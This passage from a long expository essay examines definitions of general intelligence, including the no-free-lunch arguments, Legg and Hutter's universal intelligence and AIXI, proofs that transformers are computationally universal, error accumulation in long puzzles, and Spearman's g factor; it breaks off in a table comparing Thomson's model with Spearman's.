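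They propose to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", or SAI. An SAI could learn to do better than people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns something new. They expect the best systems to be specialised, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and they don't think the same system should also fold laundry.

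They use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that a completely general system isn't feasible. They also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This second argument is separate from the theorem and works only if the tasks have little in common. A child who learns to add by carrying, for example, can do infinitely many sums without learning each one separately.

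Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share some structure, but they warn that it can also do harm, because the tasks may compete for capacity in the same network. Whether learning tasks together helps therefore depends largely on how much real tasks have in common.

### How much real problems have in common

Goldblum and colleagues tested this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million 0s in a row have a very short program. A million coin tosses almost certainly don't, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At most one string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. So if all possible data count equally, nearly all of them are noise with nothing to learn.

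Real data are far from random. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in collections of pictures and tables much further than random labels could be compressed. They then turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks into a small image, with one pixel for each column, and gave these images to networks designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same object, but in these images they were unrelated. The networks still made good predictions. The researchers' explanation is that the networks prefer simple patterns of any kind, and that the tables contain such patterns.

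Language models also favor simple sequences. GPT-3 gave much lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 models, whose parameters were random, produced simple strings of 0s and 1s far more often than complicated ones.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in arguments about how to design learning systems. Their data may make the world look more orderly than it is, because researchers mostly collect data in which they expect to find something. Even so, the experiments show that one learner can do well on many unrelated problems that people care about, which is all that most definitions of AGI require. They leave open whether a generalist can match a specialist on the specialist's own problem, so Goldfeder and colleagues could still be right about proteins and laundry.

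The theorem also supports their proposal less than they suggest. They limit the tasks SAI must learn to useful ones, to exclude an endless supply of useless ones, but they don't define "useful". With this restriction, problems no longer all count equally, so the theorem no longer applies. But anyone who defines AGI can make the same restriction. Their remaining objection is to the word "general", which they say matters because a field that takes human abilities as its model of generality may aim too low.

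### A tiny sliver of possible problems

In reply to Hassabis, Goldfeder and colleagues write that people with finite memory, time and attention can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". This is true of everything else as well.

There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels. A rule that sorts them into two groups has to give a yes or a no for each picture, so there are about 2 to the power of 10³⁰ such rules. A computer with 10²⁴ bits of memory, far more than any that exists, can be in at most 2 to the power of 10²⁴ states, so it can't represent more rules than that. Written as a decimal, the fraction of the rules it could represent would begin with more than 10²⁹ zeros after the decimal point.

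People, the $30 chess gadget and any future AGI can each learn only a sliver of all possible problems. To show that human intelligence is unusually narrow, one would have to compare the slivers. Two minds might be able to learn nearly the same problems, or quite different ones, or one might be able to learn everything the other can and more. We can't tell which of these is true from the size of the whole space.

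It also doesn't put any particular rule out of reach. A long enough list of pictures and answers would capture any rule, so a person or a computer with unlimited memory could apply it. Only a small share of rules is within reach because memory is limited, and most of the others are noise that nobody has a reason to learn.

### Chollet on the efficiency of learning

SAI resembles a definition by François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC puzzles, a test for people and AI systems. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", as quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues. The definition accounts for what a system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has already met.

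Suppose two people play chess equally well, but one needed fifty games to reach that level and the other needed fifty thousand. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent, at least at learning chess. A program might beat them both and still not count as intelligent by this definition, if its author wrote all its chess knowledge into it.

In his exchange with Aaronson, Pinker compared GPT-3 with children, though to make a different point. GPT-3 was trained on half a trillion words, which he put at about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children talk pretty well after three years. Measured by experience alone, the child learns far more efficiently. But children are born with brains that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much of a head start that gives them. Without an estimate of that head start, we can't use Chollet's definition to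 say which is more intelligent.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring only how fast a system learns. This avoids the difficulty but creates a worse one, because a system that had already practised something very similar would score highly however poorly it coped with anything new. Chollet's definition takes such practice into account. Both definitions also leave open which tasks to include, and a system that learns efficiently on one set may learn inefficiently on another. Chollet says that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense".

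### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks by including every task that a computer could set. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe an agent that takes actions and an environment that responds with observations and rewards. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. They define its intelligence as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

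- π (pi) is the agent, which is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game of chess, a maze or a simulated planet.
- V(π,μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to get in that environment. Legg and Hutter limit it to between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in bits. It is the length of the shortest program for the environment on one chosen universal computer, the reference machine.
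- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. A program of 10 bits gives a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the results over all computable environments of this sort.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intelligence test that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone says 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. People choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. Agents that make such choices score higher under these weights. Since the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, as Legg and Hutter told critics who raised it.

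By this measure Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has very little intelligence. A crude program that only records which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it would gain at least some reward in a great many environments. Legg and Hutter weren't sure whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain deals with information from human senses.

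They leave efficiency out of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Under their definition, an agent that used an impossibly large lookup table would count as intelligent, although Chollet's definition would give it no credit for answers somebody had stored beforehand.

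The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter described before he and Legg defined the measure. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, giving simpler ones more weight. It works out what would happen in each after every possible series of actions, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. The sequence that defeats its learner exists only for learners that are programs, so there is no such sequence for AIXI. On this account, no universal computer could be the ideal general intelligence, even with unlimited time and memory. Real systems can only approximate it, and they can do so in different ways. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition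 into a practical test, which they said was not straightforward because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable.

Even AIXI wouldn't be the best agent everywhere. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) points out that agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth would do better than AIXI here. Hibbard wouldn't advise anyone to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI. It would start with no knowledge of roads and might have to drive off one to learn what they are.

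### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Any universal computer can imitate any other, so a program can run on another machine if a translator is added to the front. Changing the reference machine therefore changes Kolmogorov complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits. A few thousand bits make little difference for a large collection of photographs, but even a few bits matter a great deal for Υ, because it gives the most weight to the environments with the shortest programs.

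Suppose there are two environments, Leftland and Rightland. In Leftland, an agent gets a reward of 1 if its first move is to the left, and nothing otherwise. Rightland is the other way round. The agent Lefty always goes left, and the agent Righty always goes right. On an ordinary computer, each environment takes 20 bits to describe.

Machine A looks at the first bit of any program. If it is 0, the machine runs Leftland. If it is 1, the machine treats the rest as a program for the ordinary computer. Machine A is universal, because it can run anything with one extra bit at the front. But on machine A, Leftland takes one bit and Rightland takes 21. Machine B is the same except that 0 stands for Rightland. From these two environments, the agents get the following scores:

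| Agent | Score on machine A | Score on machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Lefty | 1/2 | 1/2,097,152 |
| Righty | 1/2,097,152 | 1/2 |

Counting all the other environments doesn't change the ranking. The weights add up to no more than 1, so on machine A the environments other than Leftland have a total weight of at most 1/2. Righty's score from them is less than 1/2, because some environments never reward any agent. Lefty is therefore more intelligent on machine A and Righty on machine B, although the two machines can compute the same functions.

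Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Eight years later, Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an AIXI built around one reference machine can get close to the lowest possible score on another. They also proved that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the highest possible on some reference machine, and they called Legg and Hutter's measure "entirely subjective".

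Their main construction is a reference machine that makes an agent dogmatic. They choose any course of behaviour and define an environment that acts normally while the agent follows it, but permanently stops all rewards if the agent departs from it even once. Then they choose the machine so that this environment has a very short program. An AIXI based on that machine will follow the chosen behaviour unless doing so earns almost no reward. It never learns that departing would not have ended its rewards, because it would have to depart to find out. In a task that rewards each correct prediction of a 0 or a 1, such an agent might get only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

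The result doesn't apply to learners that only watch. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction that weights all explanations by simplicity, as AIXI does. The method makes only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a computer could produce, and changing the reference machine changes that limit by at most a constant. Two such predictors that see the same sequence will eventually make the same predictions. But an agent's actions affect what it sees, so two AIXIs with different starting assumptions may act differently, get different evidence, and never come to agree.

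Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the dogmatic machine is unnatural, but nobody has found a good way to exclude machines like it. One idea is to allow only machines that can run programs for some standard machine with a short translator. However, somebody has to choose the standard machine, and the dogmatic machine can pass this test quite easily. If its agent gives up the prescribed behaviour only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the translator takes about ten bits.

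Making the agent explore more is a better remedy. An agent designed by Tor Lattimore eventually does well on average, whatever reference machine it uses. But it has to keep trying actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and a real agent that did this might not survive long enough to benefit.

Hutter had also proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter showed that the same is true of every agent, so the result doesn't set AIXI apart. For any agent, there is a computable environment (one a computer could run) that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else. So no agent does at least as well as every other agent in all computable environments.

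### Is the world simple?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski welcome Legg and Hutter's idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but reject the extra weight for simple ones. Even a perfect reference machine would not resolve their objection, because they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real. Machine-learning researchers have good practical reasons to prefer simple hypotheses, since a complicated one can match every accident in the data and then fail on new cases, but this doesn't mean that the truth is simple.

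They add that simplicity and complexity coexist, since particles form galaxies and molecules form mammals. This is a weak point against Legg and Hutter, because a short program can produce very complicated-looking output, as Rule 110 does. The critics' main objection is harder to answer, because the compression experiments by Goldblum and colleagues give some evidence that real data have short descriptions, but they don't single out a weight that halves with every extra bit.

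Dominitz and Manski are most interested in problems that more data can't solve. Suppose two-thirds of the people in a survey reply, and half of those say yes. The true share could be anything from a third, if everyone who didn't reply would have said no, to two-thirds, if they would all have said yes. Asking more people in the same way won't narrow the range if a third of them still don't reply. Getting a single figure requires an assumption about how the people who didn't reply would have answered. Two minds with unlimited time, memory and data of this sort could make different assumptions and disagree forever without either making a mistake.

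According to Dominitz and Manski, decision theory doesn't provide a single right answer in these cases. It can rule out any choice that is sometimes worse than another and never better. Several reasonable choices usually remain, and which is best depends on facts nobody has. Dominitz and Manski suspect that superintelligent machines might not agree on what "simple" means.

### Pinker's many intelligences

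In the essay that Aaronson published alongside his own reply, Steven Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He made an exception for the g factor, which he compared to horsepower, a useful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball strategy is intelligent therefore depends on whether the team wants to win or lose, and it may also depend on whether the game follows professional or college rules. He concluded that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and predicted better and better gadgets instead of one all-powerful algorithm.

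Pinker and Legg define intelligence in nearly the same way. Legg and Hutter then add up an agent's success over all goals and environments, but Pinker thinks such a total makes no sense. The reference machine problem partly supports Pinker, because any total depends on weights that somebody has to choose.

But Pinker's basketball example is about different strategies, and one player can have many of them. Somebody who reads both rule books can work out how to win or lose under each, yet it would be odd to say that she had four intelligences. His definition doesn't limit how many goals and environments one mind can learn to handle, which is what matters here.

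His evidence from language models is also out of date. He wrote in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write an article or a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. People now use a single language model for all three.

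## Language models as universal computers, in proof and in practice

Hassabis called both brains and AI foundation models approximate Turing machines. The evidence for brains is that a person with pencil and paper can follow any rule table. The evidence for language models is largely mathematical proofs. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can run any program. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single transformer of fixed precision can. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about what may grow when a problem gets longer.

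### How a transformer computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its neural network, a transformer, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, giving some earlier tokens more weight than others. After the last layer, the transformer produces a score for every possible next token. A separate program uses the scores to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the transformer again on the result.

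Only the text carries over from one token to the next, so it can serve as scratch paper. Reasoning models use it this way when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same number of operations in a row for every token, however hard the question is. It typically rounds numbers to 16 bits or fewer. Its context window limits how many tokens it can take in at a time, so it can receive only finitely many different inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, the number of possible inputs has about five million digits. Used by itself, a transformer is therefore a finite automaton, as a laptop is. A proof that transformers are universal has to relax at least one of these limits.

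### Proofs that let something grow

In an early proof, Jorge Pérez and colleagues described a transformer that writes out the steps of a Turing machine one at a time. It uses attention to retrieve the last symbol written on the square under the machine's head. To do this, it must distinguish every position in the text, which takes more digits of precision as the text gets longer. *Big Bird* (2020) calls unlimited precision an unrealistic but necessary assumption, since transformers without it are finite-state machines.

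In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) let precision grow much more slowly, so a text a thousand times longer needs only about ten more bits, multiplied by a constant. Without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve. These circuits are networks of logic gates that get wider for longer inputs but no deeper. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, those with an efficient method.

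Suppose the input is a list of one-way streets, and the question is whether a driver can get from the station to the harbour. A route may run through hundreds of junctions, and a network with fifty layers can't follow it one junction at a time in a single pass. Li and Wang report a later result by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer with a fixed number of layers needs a chain of thought whose length grows at least in proportion to the size of such a problem. Writing out the steps therefore lets the same network solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

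Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most of these proofs are about families of models. If the window or the precision has to grow with the input, each longer input needs a different transformer. They compare this with building one circuit to add ten-digit numbers and a larger one to add eleven-digit numbers. Having a circuit for every length doesn't make any one of them universal. All the proofs of this kind that they survey let the window grow, and only two keep precision constant.

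Li and Wang's proof uses a transformer whose parameters and precision stay fixed, while only its context window grows. The transformer imitates a Post machine, which stores its data in a queue, reading and deleting the symbol at the front and adding a new one at the back. A context window works in much the same way, dropping old tokens at one end and adding new ones at the other. To imitate a Turing machine that uses 1,000 squares of tape and runs for a million steps, the transformer needs a window of about 1,000 tokens and has to write about a billion tokens, give or take a constant factor.

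Cui and colleagues also count Li and Wang's transformer as a family, which seems too strict. It is universal in the same sense as a laptop, because lengthening its window changes only how it encodes positions, and an explicit formula gives that change. But Li and Wang constructed this transformer by hand, and nobody has shown that the windows of the models companies train could be extended forever in this way.

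Their transformer also uses a simplified form of attention, called hardmax, that puts all its weight on the best match. Real models use softmax, which always spreads some weight over every token. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) gave what they describe as the first proof of universality for softmax transformers that write out steps. Softmax is good at counting how often something occurs in the text, so their transformer imitates a machine that has only a few counters, which it can add to, subtract from and check for zero. Such a machine is universal but very slow. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) reports that the number of tokens grows exponentially with the number of steps in the original program. If the number doubled with each step, a fifty-step program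 would take about a million billion tokens.

Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction is closer to the models people use. It has softmax attention and heavily rounded numbers, but the network gets larger as the computation gets longer. Going from a thousand steps to a million only about doubles the number of layers and the width of each. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format would be precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, while some earlier constructions can fail on short texts even with 32 bits.

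### Existing and learning

All these proofs show that some setting of the parameters would work, but not that training would find it. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) makes this point about its own result, a single transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The prompt has the same role as the program on a universal machine's tape. But the existence of this transformer doesn't imply that a real one learns to work that way.

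Brösamle and Eckstein tested how well theory predicts learning. They trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by a standard search, which tries a digit, continues until it reaches a contradiction, and then goes back to try another. Some models wrote out the whole search, while others periodically replaced what they had written with a summary. The models that summarised reliably solved very hard Sudokus, but models of the same size that wrote everything out failed once the text exceeded a certain length. Making those models larger helped, as the theory suggests, but raising their precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. The theory predicts learning less reliably for finite automata, because transformers can imitate them in principle but are hard to train to do so.

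Jiang and colleagues came closest to a guarantee about learning. They proved that an idealised training procedure, given only examples up to some length, would eventually produce a network that is correct on inputs of every length. They also trained real transformers on tasks such as recognising prime numbers, which then handled longer inputs than they were trained on. The guarantee applies only to the idealised procedure, which favours small and simple networks, not to the methods that companies use.

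### Running a universal machine on Gemini

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, avoided the problem of learning by testing an existing model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. They used a Lag system, a set of rules for rewriting a line of symbols. Each rule looks at the first two symbols, adds one or two symbols to the end of the line, and deletes the first symbol. They translated a universal Turing machine with fifteen states and two symbols into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols.

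They then put all the rules into one prompt and set the model to always choose its highest-scoring token, so the same input would always produce the same output. They gave it each of the 2,027 pairs of symbols, and it produced the right output every time. They concluded from this that Gemini could run any program if a simple loop fed it the next two symbols and added its output to the end of the line.

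Sixteen of the rules add two symbols instead of one, so the line can grow without limit. Without them, the line would stay the same length and the system wouldn't be universal. The system is also extremely slow. By the paper's formulas, on a line of 1,000 symbols, moving the Turing machine's head one square to the left takes 2,000 calls to the model, and moving it one square to the right takes about a billion.

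This result uses a trained model with its parameters unchanged, so Cui and colleagues' objection to families doesn't apply. But most of the line is outside the model, which receives only its rules and two symbols at a time. Schuurmans and colleagues also proved that a much simpler language model, which chooses its next token by looking up the last three in a table, is universal in the same way. A programmer could replace Gemini with a list of the 2,027 rules, and the output would be identical. Gemini is in the same position as the clerk who runs somebody else's AI from a printout. The experiment shows that Gemini could follow a long list of rules very accurately, but the universality comes from the rules, the loop and the unlimited line.

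### The effect of outside memory

Cui and colleagues show that the computational power of a language model system depends heavily on the program that decides which text the model sees. In each case they analyze, the transformer has a fixed window and fixed precision. If the program replaces old text with a short summary whenever the window fills up, the whole system is no more powerful than a finite automaton. It can't check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical, because a fixed-length summary has replaced the first string by the time it reaches the second. If the program instead moves the window along the text and adds each new token at the end, the system can do whatever a Turing machine can do with tape proportional to the length of the input. If the model can read and write a separate memory, the system can be universal.

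Coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use summaries of this kind. They can usually also save files and run programs, which makes them computationally much more powerful than a finite automaton. Cui and colleagues point out that any system that can run Python programs is universal, whichever language model it uses.

Qiao and colleagues' proof about single transformers starts from sums such as 1 + 1 + ... + 1. Every extra 1 changes the answer, but a network with fixed precision eventually can't distinguish one length from another. A finite automaton has the same difficulty counting a's. Even with unlimited precision, the effect of changing one token shrinks roughly in proportion to the length of the text, so changing one digit in a million-token sum barely affects the network's scores, though it changes the right answer. Jiang and colleagues' transformer avoids this problem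 because its attention gets sharper as the text gets longer, which doesn't happen in Qiao and colleagues' version.

Qiao and colleagues also proved that a transformer of fixed precision becomes part of a universal system if it works in a loop with a memory and a few simple tools. None of the proofs makes a trained model universal by itself:

| Proof | What grows with the problem | What is universal |
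|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | The text and the precision | The architecture |
| Li and Wang | The context window | The architecture, with one set of parameters for all lengths |
| Jiang and colleagues | The text and the precision | The architecture |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | The text and, slowly, the network | The architecture |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | A line of symbols outside the model | An existing model plus outside memory |
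| Qiao and colleagues | A memory outside the model | A constructed model plus outside memory and tools |

Merrill and Sabharwal's result about P belongs with the proofs about architecture.

### Tests on long puzzles

A universal system must also carry out its steps correctly, and real models make mistakes. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested how well models do this, using puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. It compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's V3.

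One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. The method is easy to state. On every other move, starting with the first, the player moves the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction. On the moves in between, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is.

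On easy puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On harder puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both kinds scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning lets models handle harder puzzles before they fail, but that the same basic limits remain.

A reply soon followed, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argues that the scoring could treat a model as failing to reason when it knew the method but the full list of moves was too long to write out. It also objects that some of the puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them, and that the length of a solution is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is.

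The objection about impossible puzzles is fair, but it doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution. The objection about length explains only some of the failures. At ten tokens a move, fifteen discs take more than 300,000 tokens, too many for the models of the time to write in one answer. But *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) notes that models had a high success rate only up to five or six discs. Seven discs take 127 moves, which fit easily into one answer.

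### How errors add up

A model can fail on a long puzzle without losing the ability to reason. If it gets each move right with the same probability, and one wrong move ruins the answer, its chance of success is that probability multiplied by itself once for every move:

| Discs | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
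| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time looks competent at five discs and hopeless at ten. So a collapse in the score needn't mean a collapse in the underlying ability. A small improvement per move can also make a large difference to the final result.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the facts they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own errors. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

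One remedy is to remove the history. *LEAD* (2026) compares models that work through a whole puzzle in one context with a method that gives the model only the current position and asks for one move and the resulting position. Earlier mistakes in the text then can't influence later moves, though a wrong position still gets passed on. *LEAD* tests both approaches on the Tower of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, where the number of moves grows much more slowly, so that ten pieces on each side take only 120 moves. It also distinguishes between choosing the wrong move and choosing the right one but recording its result incorrectly.

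*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* combines single steps of this kind with voting. Its system, MAKER, samples each move several times and accepts an answer once it leads every other answer by a set number of votes. It also discards answers that show signs of faulty reasoning, such as a wrong format. MAKER solved the twenty-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes just over a million moves, without an error.

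Voting greatly reduces the chance of error. Suppose each attempt is right 999 times in 1,000, all wrong attempts agree on the same wrong move, and a move is accepted once it leads by three votes. The odds against the wrong move winning are then 999 × 999 × 999 to 1, or about a billion to one. Over a million moves, the chance of any error is only about one in a thousand. Without voting, a model with the same accuracy has a 36% chance of solving the ten-disc puzzle without an error. Voting requires at least three calls to the model for every move.

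Voting works only if the attempts don't tend towards the same mistake. If a position leads the model to the same wrong move most of the time, more votes make that move more certain to win. MAKER's designers gave the model the method for solving the puzzle, so the run tested whether the model could follow the method, not whether it could discover it. They acknowledge that a programmer could have written code to solve the puzzle. They chose it because its length is easy to control and every move is easy to check.

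Qiao and colleagues found a smaller effect on a more ordinary task. They gave three models 1,300 arithmetic problems with between one and thirty operations. Each model either answered in one go, with optional written reasoning, or worked in a loop, where it chose the next operation, calculated the result, and had a tool write it back into the problem. The loop raised GLM4.5-air's overall accuracy from 73% to 83%. On problems with thirty operations, it raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air.

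The loop also caused new failures. GLM4.5-air's mathematical mistakes fell from 341 to 126, but its cut-off or wrongly formatted answers rose from 11 to 90. On short problems the loop sometimes did no better than a single answer, or did worse, because each extra call could introduce an error. The models tested were fairly small or older even when the paper came out in 2026, so the figures don't show how far the best current models can get without help.

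### People make mistakes too

A person asked to recite the moves for ten discs without paper or a puzzle to look at would probably lose track too. Long calculations can go wrong even on paper. The Victorian mathematician William Shanks spent years calculating π by hand to 707 decimal places. In the 1940s D. F. Ferguson discovered an error at the 528th place that made all the later digits useless, but nobody concluded from it that Shanks couldn't do arithmetic.

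People who relied on long calculations often had them done twice and compared the results. In 1821, Charles Babbage and John Herschel were checking two sets of astronomical calculations against each other and found so many errors that Babbage wished a steam engine could do the work. MAKER's voting is a more elaborate form of the same precaution. So needing outside memory and repeated checking to finish a long procedure doesn't distinguish a model from people.

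People do have one advantage over the models in these tests. Someone who gets lost in a long sum may notice that the total looks wrong, go back to find the mistake and lay the work out differently. In the million-move run, the designers divided the task into moves and set up the voting in advance, and Qiao and colleagues chose the tools that would fetch the numbers and put the results back. But in Shojaee and colleagues' test, the models had to organise the work themselves, and they did badly on the longer puzzles.

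### What an approximate Turing machine can do

A language model with outside memory and enough error correction can compute exactly the same functions as a person with pencil and paper. This supports Hassabis's comparison of models with brains, as long as "same kind" means able to compute the same functions. But the same is true of the table of 2,027 rules, so we can infer very little about a model's intelligence from it.

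Li and Wang suggest that, because of universality, one fixed transformer could in principle have "a form of general reasoning ability". They point out that their transformer could run a method that Leonid Levin devised in the 1970s for any problem whose solutions a computer can check. The method runs all possible programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time, and checks their outputs. It is as fast as the best possible program apart from a constant factor.

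The difficulty is the constant factor, which roughly doubles with every bit in the length of the best program. If that program is 1,000 bits long, shorter than this paragraph, the factor is around 10³⁰⁰. A trained model is useful because what it learnt in training often lets it find a good answer without trying every possibility.

Universality can't explain why some models are better than others either. If GPT-3 and a much newer model were each put in a loop with a memory and followed the rules reliably, they would compute the same functions. Yet the newer model could write a working program that GPT-3 couldn't, find the mistake in a proof, or see before starting a long task that it will need notes. As Cui and colleagues say, Turing-completeness doesn't show whether a model can acquire a solution, apply it to new cases, or use it reliably.

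## Whether humans and animals have one general ability

Two universal minds can be good at very different things, and only tests can show what each is good at. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as French and mathematics with their ability to tell musical notes apart. Children who did well at one tended to do well at the others. Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025), in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, call this pattern one of the most consistently replicated findings in psychology.

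Adults with large vocabularies are also, on average, better at fitting shapes together and at repeating a list of digits backwards. Spearman suggested that all such tasks draw on one general ability, which he called *g*. Abilities didn't have to be related in this way, because time spent on French leaves less time for mathematics, and children who were strong in one might have been weak in the other.

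### The one-factor model

In Spearman's model, a person's score on a test has two parts. One depends on the person's *g*, and the other on abilities that only this test requires, together with luck. The correlation between a test and *g* is the test's loading. If *g* is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a shape puzzle 0.6. The model then predicts these correlations:

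- Vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- Vocabulary and shapes: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- Arithmetic and shapes: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance, or spread in people's scores, that *g* explains. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about 50% on average. For real sets of tests, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, put the typical share at around 40%, while *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives 40–60%. In a British sample of 76,783 people, described in *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, *g* explained 38.9% of the variance in four short tests of memory and speed.

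The estimate of *g* does not depend heavily on the choice of tests. When the researchers swapped some of the tests in the British sample for others, the new estimates correlated with the original at 0.8 or higher. According to *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory*, different sets of tests give statistically equivalent *g* factors if each set is broad enough. Burkart and colleagues add that *g* predicts school results, job performance and health better than scores for specific abilities do.

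*g* can predict all this without anyone knowing what it measures, and it might not be a single thing. Spearman thought it was a kind of mental energy. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* notes that later researchers proposed mental speed instead, and that the meaning of *g* is still actively debated.

### The same correlations without a general ability

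In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations could arise without any general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent processes, later called bonds, and that each test uses a random selection of them. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that in this model every bond is equally likely to be used in a test, and tests correlate because they share some bonds.

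Suppose there are 10,000 processes, each equally important, and being good at one tells you nothing about how good you are at another. The vocabulary test uses 64% of them, the arithmetic test 49% and the shape puzzle 36%. Since each test selects at random, the arithmetic test will use about 49% of the 6,400 processes that the vocabulary test uses, or 3,136. The correlation between two tests is the number of processes they share, divided by the square root of the product of their totals:

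| Tests | Processes used by each | Shared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 6,400 and 4,900 | 3,136 | 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56 |
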